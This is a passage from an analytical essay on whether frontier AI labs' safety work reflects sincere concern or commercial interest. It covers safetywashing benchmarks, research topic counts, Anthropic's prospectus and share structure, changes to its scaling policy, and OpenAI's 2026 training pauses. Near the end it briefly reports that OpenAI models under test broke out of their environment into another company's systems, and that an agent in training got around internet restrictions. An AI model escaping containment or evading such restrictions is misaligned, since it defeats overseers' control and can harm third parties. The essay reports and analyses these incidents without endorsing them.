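| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
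| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting users' tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general capability correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks behave much like capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with capability. A developer can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They suggest three causes: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and academics present their work as safety research to win grants.

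A safety improvement can still be useful when it correlates highly with capability. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses is safer in a hospital, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability improves some safety properties but stress that it also makes misuse more dangerous.

The finding means that a company that cared only about sales would probably have improved its scores on the first four benchmarks anyway, so good scores on them are weak evidence of concern about safety. Research on sycophancy or weapons knowledge is better evidence, because bigger models do worse on those tests unless somebody works on the problem. It still isn't conclusive, since a company might do that work to avoid lawsuits or regulation.

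The problem affects a good part of the safety literature. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 457 concern alignment training and 164 concern scalable oversight, the supervision of AI that people can't easily check. Together they make up 27% of the total, and Ren and colleagues found that common benchmarks in both areas mostly track capability. Many of these papers may still contain real advances in safety, but a count of papers can't separate those from advances that only make a better product.

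### What company researchers study and leave out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. They drew these from 9,439 papers on generative AI, according to the abstract, though the totals in the paper's table add up to 8,261. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so *Safetywashing*, which had two of its twelve authors at Berkeley, would count as a sixth of a Berkeley paper.

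Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', which contradicts the simple claim that companies neglect the subject. But company researchers concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords to see who studies the risks of AI in use. The percentages below are shares of each group's papers on generative AI.

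| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
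| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Company researchers wrote about accuracy at twice the rate of university researchers, and about misinformation at about a third of the university rate. We would expect this if profit guided their research, because inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly hurts other people. But both groups studied persuasion and flattery equally rarely, even though these could also embarrass a company.

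Strauss and colleagues blame ideology as well as commercial incentives for the focus on laboratory research. In their view, people who worry about human extinction see the model itself as the danger, so they study it in the laboratory and pay less attention to how customers use it. A company that would rather not publicise its product's faults would also prefer laboratory work, so the topic counts can't distinguish between the two motives.

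The keyword search is also crude. *Safetywashing* tests models for both flattery and common misconceptions, but the search would find no keywords in its abstract. The search uses the same keywords for companies and universities, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

Company research is even more prominent when measured by citations. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. But such totals can depend on very few papers. Strauss and colleagues say their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

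More recent figures for the leading labs are rougher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers by title alone. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The blogger concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023. In the conference count, DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 safety papers, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51. DeepMind's lead is weak evidence of its priorities, since it publishes far more papers than the other two.

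### Unpublished work and choice of employer

In a forum discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one reader objected that frontier labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models. If so, safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, 30 of them on safety, and publishes 24 of the safety projects and 14 of the others. Safety then makes up 63% of its publications. If the lab later publishes 28 of the other projects because it has products to promote, safety's share falls to 46%, although its research hasn't changed. The blogger acknowledges that something similar might explain Anthropic's decline.

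Safety work can go unpublished too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that companies would say safety is part of their ordinary product work, which often doesn't lead to a paper. Budgets and staff time would be better measures of a company's priorities, but outsiders rarely see them.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Companies' growing presence on highly cited papers may mean that they steer the field, but they also hire people who are already influential and give them the computing power to do work that others cite. A company's researchers may avoid studying misinformation because managers discourage it, or because people who care about the topic prefer to work at a university. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI may join Anthropic to study that problem, but would have studied it elsewhere too.

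Following individual researchers would help to distinguish these possibilities. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and companies, so there should be enough cases to study. If researchers drop a topic soon after joining a company, while similar colleagues who stayed at the university keep working on it, the employer is probably the reason. If they had already lost interest before moving, the company's mix of topics mostly reflects who chose to work there.

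## Accounts, prospectuses and corporate structure

Outsiders got their first detailed look at the finances of an independent frontier lab in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic had to file it before selling shares to the public. A week later, the company added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

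### How far to trust a prospectus

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly listed shares can sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of an important fact, or is misleading because it leaves something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A false claim in a blog post about a private company's values carries much less legal risk.

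This applies mainly to facts that someone can check. A court could establish that a revenue figure was false, but it would struggle to call Anthropic's promise to "strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of powerful AI untrue. The risk warnings are weak evidence for a different reason. A company is harder to sue over a danger it described in advance, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. The filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) therefore adds little to the evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid. Similarly, a company would have to warn investors about a serious dispute with the Pentagon whether it had acted on principle or misjudged the negotiations.

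### Revenue and computing bills

The table follows from the figures in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of computing power it used under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

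The net losses are far larger but less informative. They came to $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and another $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for Anthropic. The losses grew because investors came to expect more profit, so they are not evidence that Anthropic puts its mission before profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion on hand.

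Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for the direction of AI development. The company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70.7 billion is due within a year (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A company might sign such contracts for profit, because it expects demand to keep soaring, or out of conviction, because it expects AI to transform the world, but in either case it then needs sales to pay for them.

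### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so most of the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot enforce it.

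The legal form still gives directors more freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A benefit corporation's charter is supposed to prevent that situation. But directors who are allowed to give up money may not be willing to do it, and another scholar, Sarah Kreps, expects "the real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

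Anthropic warns investors that caution may cost them money. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company's risk assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. The warning protects Anthropic because shareholders who lose money on a delayed model can't easily claim that the company misled them. It also means executives can't later excuse the release of a dangerous model by saying they were keeping a promise to investors.

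Under Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need explicit approval from the board and a separate trust if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the danger unavoidable. That argument is close to the usual one for building AI before competitors do. The approval requirement is therefore a check on executives who could abuse it.

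Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The November amendment, which Rijo quotes, treats the same development as a hazard. In it, Anthropic says it "may imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules.

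According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own, because most of the measures it favours would have to apply to the whole industry. A company that fears disaster but distrusts its rivals would take this position, but so might one that cares only about sales, since a joint slowdown wouldn't send its customers elsewhere. If the rivals agreed to slow down, Anthropic's response would show which description fits better.

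The company reports on its mission separately. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust. Daniela Amodei's foreword lists benefits such as new protein designs, faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These are all uses of Anthropic's product, so they give little sign of what the company would do if its mission conflicted with revenue.

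Anthropic's clearest sacrifices are gifts. Besides matching donations, it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Shareholders gave up a large sum, but the gift doesn't restrict which models Anthropic builds, and the fund gains if the shares rise.

### Who holds the votes

The public offering came to $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Most of this money bought little or no control, because Anthropic has five classes of shares.

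| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
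| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three when they agree. If most of them can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose this share once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

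Investors used to have slightly more say. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, lists who elected the seven directors before the company went public: holders of ordinary shares elected two, the trust four, and investors with voting preferred shares one. Investors therefore gave up a guaranteed seat just as the company raised more money than ever. If selection by funding worked mainly through shareholders' votes, we would expect the opposite. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan as saying the founders' votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

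Founders of ordinary technology companies also want that insulation, so it doesn't prove an unusual motive. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic goes further in separating control from wealth. Its founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their majority of the general vote. This fits Tyler Cowen's view that the heads of AI companies care more about power than money, though they may want the power to protect the mission.

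The trust is supposed to restrain the founders as well as the investors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four at the time of the filing were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can resist the founders only as long as enough of the staff support it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes unease among the staff about the listing, which is therefore relevant to who controls the company.

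Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend the trust themselves. Sharma notes that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

People appointed to guard a company's mission can also make things worse. Fortune (2026) reports Fried and Reiter's argument about the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner the rights permanently. The case shows the risk of guardians depending on a more powerful owner. It is less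 relevant to a trust that elects most of the board, unless founders and employees overrule the trust.

### Suppliers as a source of pressure

Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without having any votes. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), documents filed with the prospectus allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic and offers loans to help pay for it. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

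The share sale gave Anthropic some protection. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, for a total of about $264 billion. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost. If Anthropic sold nothing for 90 days, it would spend about $18 billion on computing commitments and, at the third-quarter rate, $7 billion or $8 billion on other expenses, or about a tenth of that total. Delaying a single new model would cost far less because customers would keep paying for the old ones.

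Anthropic can therefore afford a pause in the short run, so a lack of money would not explain a decision in the next year or two either to hold back a dangerous model or to release one. Falling behind for several years would be harder to afford, given the size of its commitments.

### Google and OpenAI

Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). At this scale, even Google has to persuade outside investors that the spending will pay off, as start-ups do, though its advertising income had seemed to free it from that pressure.

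Google also profits from a competitor's success. It owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, and Anthropic had agreed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. In the race models, a stake in the rival's winnings reduces the pressure to cut corners. But 13.4% is well below the roughly 45% needed to remove the problem in the example based on Tan's model, and Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. Google's investment could make Google less worried about losing without having the same effect on Anthropic.

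Outsiders could not check OpenAI's finances as closely as Anthropic's because OpenAI was still private. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, mention reports that it had put off its own listing until 2027. The data firm PitchBook estimates that OpenAI had revenue of at least $3.7 billion and a net margin of −134% in 2024, which implies a loss of about $5 billion. Press reports that year described internal projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026.

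Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's computing bill has been tripling every year.

### How much goes to safety

American accounting rules don't require AI companies to report safety spending separately, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work.

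The 6% figure also leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of the total must be lower. If the 6% held for the whole third quarter, Anthropic spent at most about $600 million on safety compute, even if all its computing power went to research. That is less than a third of the charge for matching staff donations. However, much safety work needs people more than chips, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute, the oversight of AI agents and AI's part in research, but not the share of staff or money that goes to safety.

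Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to change if the labs agreed to slow down together. This suggests that competition keeps the safety share lower than it would otherwise be, although Anthropic also has an interest in explaining a low figure this way.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a better-known promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The promise didn't cover compute acquired later. If OpenAI's stock of compute has tripled each year, as its computing bill has, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 0.7% of the stock three years later. OpenAI dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024, less than a year after the promise. The 20% was a promised share of a fixed stock, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is an estimate of actual use in one week.

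A lab that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives, but it also delays the better services that more capable AI would bring. Taking it from customers delays neither the dangers nor the better services, but it reduces the services customers get now. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the lab develops AI at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%.

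Those percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. But Gan's distinction suggests a test of motive. If a lab takes compute for safety research from paying customers, it loses sales immediately, so the decision would be a costly signal that it cares about safety. Taking the compute from future models might sacrifice either profit or a research ambition, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

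### Do different legal forms lead to the same place?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) examines whether corporate structure affects what AI companies do. The study covers three companies that all promise to benefit humanity. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company with capped returns and then became a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque compares these structures with the companies' conduct and considers how outsiders could enforce their missions. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, largely because training and running AI takes so much capital.

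Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form, since they also differ in age, products and leadership. All three are at the frontier. If labs rarely get there without accepting investors' terms, frontier labs will look commercial whatever effect legal form has. A fairer test would include organisations that refused those terms and fell behind.

OpenAI's history is better evidence, because one company used several structures. But the 2017 emails show that OpenAI changed its legal form because it needed capital, which makes it hard to tell what effect the form itself had. That supports Lévesque's point about capital. It also means that OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't prove that a strong legal structure would fail at a company that already had enough money.

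The claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favour of money is too strong. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is at least an apparent exception, although Lévesque could answer that the refusal was good for business in the long run. Critics can explain every sacrifice this way unless they specify in advance how soon the benefit should appear.

Ordinary investors also accept years of losses, so the labs' losses are weak evidence of sincerity, though some people cite them. Amazon didn't make an annual profit until 2003, and a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify years of losses, just as it could justify buying a stake in DeepMind before it had revenue. Anthropic's backers could be pleased with their investment without believing in its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) put the company's value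 at $965 billion in May, half a year before its listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Losses would be evidence of belief if a lab kept accepting them after forecasting that it would never recover the money. Public accounts don't include those forecasts, but board papers might. Board papers could also show whether the directors the trust elected had ever blocked a profitable release that the founders wanted.

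## Decisions in which safety and revenue pointed different ways

Anthropic's accounts show that the company could afford to hold back a model, but not whether it would. Decisions are better evidence when the rival explanations predict different choices. The strength of that evidence depends on what the company gave up and what it could hope to get in return.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

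In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and the outside directors held no shares. If the board had cared mainly about revenue, it would be unlikely to have removed Altman a year after the release of ChatGPT. It might have done so if it put the mission first and no longer trusted him, and we would then expect it to stand by the decision whatever investors said.

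On Friday 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public.

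By Monday, Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days of the dismissal, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

Microsoft's offer changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. The directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost no staff while an ordinary corporation tried to build AGI. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that letting OpenAI collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That position made sense only if the collapse would also stop the work.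 Even a director who cared only about safety could therefore have decided to give in.

The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But many of them admired Altman or resented a decision that nobody had explained, and we can't tell from the signatures which reason mattered most. The board had full legal power, but it lost to Microsoft, an investor with no votes, because the staff could leave and Microsoft could employ them. This supports the argument about selection by funding, though the pressure came through jobs and computing power instead of shareholders' votes.

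It is less clear that the board dismissed Altman over safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and blamed a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. He had also complained to her about a paper on costly signals that she co-wrote for CSET, which praised Anthropic for delaying a chatbot. If directors can't trust what they are told about safety, their distrust is hard to separate from concern about safety. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence for the safety explanation, and Altman's return is much better evidence of who could overrule the board.

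### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made a series of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of giving real help with biological weapons, for example, the company would pause training or delay the release unless it had matching safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate protection. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

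The commitment always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the company's existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

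Anthropic's main reason for not pausing alone is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it did pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities have been more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk is high. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results don't persuade them.

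Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old policy also made it harder to assess models honestly, because finding that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced the company to slow down or pause, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

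The timing fits the profit explanation closely. A company that cares only about revenue should keep a promise only until it is about to become expensive. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements that quickly without a pause, potentially for years, or something with a similar effect. Anthropic's revenue growth during 2026 gives some idea of what a long pause would have put at risk.

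Anthropic's revision, which dropped the pledge, counts against the safety explanation if a careful company should refuse to build anything it can't make safe. If a careful company should instead stay ahead of careless competitors, dropping the pledge was the right decision, and a company seeking profit would have done the same.

Critics mostly object to how Anthropic described the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound the company. Another points out that Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky through marriage, stood to become very rich when Anthropic listed its shares. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding pledge, but says he never expected such policies to produce a voluntary pause. The outline for these policies published in 2023, which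 he helped develop, already had an exception for reckless rivals. Outsiders who relied on the simpler promise still have a reasonable complaint, since the exception was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind when the time came to pause. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone. They prefer the last option, after an initially negative reaction, but recognise that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while carrying on will not have the same effect.

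Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match competitors' safety if all of them have strong protections. The first promise closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

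This promise could soon be tested. Anthropic has told investors that it may be close to AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is roughly what it means by "highly capable". However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has a clear lead, and a company that wanted to avoid a delay could easily conclude that a rival was close behind.

### Mythos for selected partners, then Fable for everyone

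Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. A company that feared misuse would give defenders a head start in this way, even though selling the model widely would bring in revenue sooner.

The fear had some basis. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to advertise the model, although it could have exaggerated a real danger for the same purpose.

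On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company had kept models this capable off the open market for about two months. We can't say how much it lost in sales, but its revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, so the restriction didn't stop it from growing.

Two months is also much less than seven, so if competitors were roughly on trend, Anthropic could wait and still release the first model of this kind. The delay might therefore have cost it little commercially. A shortage of chips could be another reason for limiting access, because a very large model is expensive to serve to everyone. Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term computing later in the year suggests that capacity was tight, though it doesn't prove that capacity affected the April decision.

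The earlier caution may have been sincere despite the general release. If Anthropic restricted access to let defenders repair their software and to build safeguards, it had to end the restriction at some point. Its motive is easier to judge by whether it decided in advance what defenders and safeguards must achieve, and kept to that standard when the work took longer than expected. The motive looks more like profit than safety if the restriction ended when a competitor was about to catch up rather than when the work was done.

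Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 soon after its release doesn't count as a test case, because it followed the US export control directive.

### OpenAI stops training twice

When Karnofsky defended the new policy in February, he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a framework. OpenAI came fairly close to doing so that summer.

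In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and into part of another AI company's systems. In early August, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed model development. The measures included a two-week pause, for the latest models intended for release, in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs gave it more evidence of alignment.

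OpenAI paused work a second time after an AI agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Beijing business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running normally, and that OpenAI would start a new training run instead of resuming the affected one.

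OpenAI says its security work in the summer caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. The company said it wouldn't pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and probably cost little revenue at the time because customers could keep using the existing products. OpenAI would lose revenue later if a new model arrived after a competitor's.

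When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, there was a real possibility that its rivals would carry on. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards it described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies had reversed their usual roles, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's decision fits the safety explanation, which predicts that a company will slow down after alarming results even if its rivals carry on.

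But almost any company would stop a system that had just broken into someone else's computers. A repeat could bring lawsuits, new regulation and awkward questions from investors. OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Replacing them would have been expensive, so even a purely commercial employer had a reason to pause.

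Some of OpenAI's choices went beyond fixing the problem. After the July incident, it could have fixed its test environments and immediately started the largest run, but it waited for evidence about the model's behaviour. It also put safety and alignment work first when it moved projects to more secure systems. OpenAI stopped more of its work after the September incident, even though by its own account that incident was less serious. A cautious lawyer might have recommended the same thing after a second incident in three months, so this is only moderate evidence for the safety explanation.

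The pauses did not keep Astra off the market. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. Like Anthropic, it revised its rules when its models approached the levels at which the rules would matter most. Both companies can reasonably say that they know more about the dangers than they did in 2023, but they could also see from the same knowledge how much the old rules would cost them.

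The contrast with Anthropic was smaller than the August announcements suggested. The Beijing daily reports that after its own security incidents Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. Nolan puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000, so about 3% of them moved. If those engineers would otherwise have improved products, Anthropic also gave up some product development, though it never announced a general pause.

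### Moonshot removes hacking material

The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its models' parameters, so it can't use some of the precautions available to OpenAI and Anthropic. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't screen their requests or withdraw the model. So it has to limit a model's dangerous skills before publication, for example by leaving material about them out of the training data.

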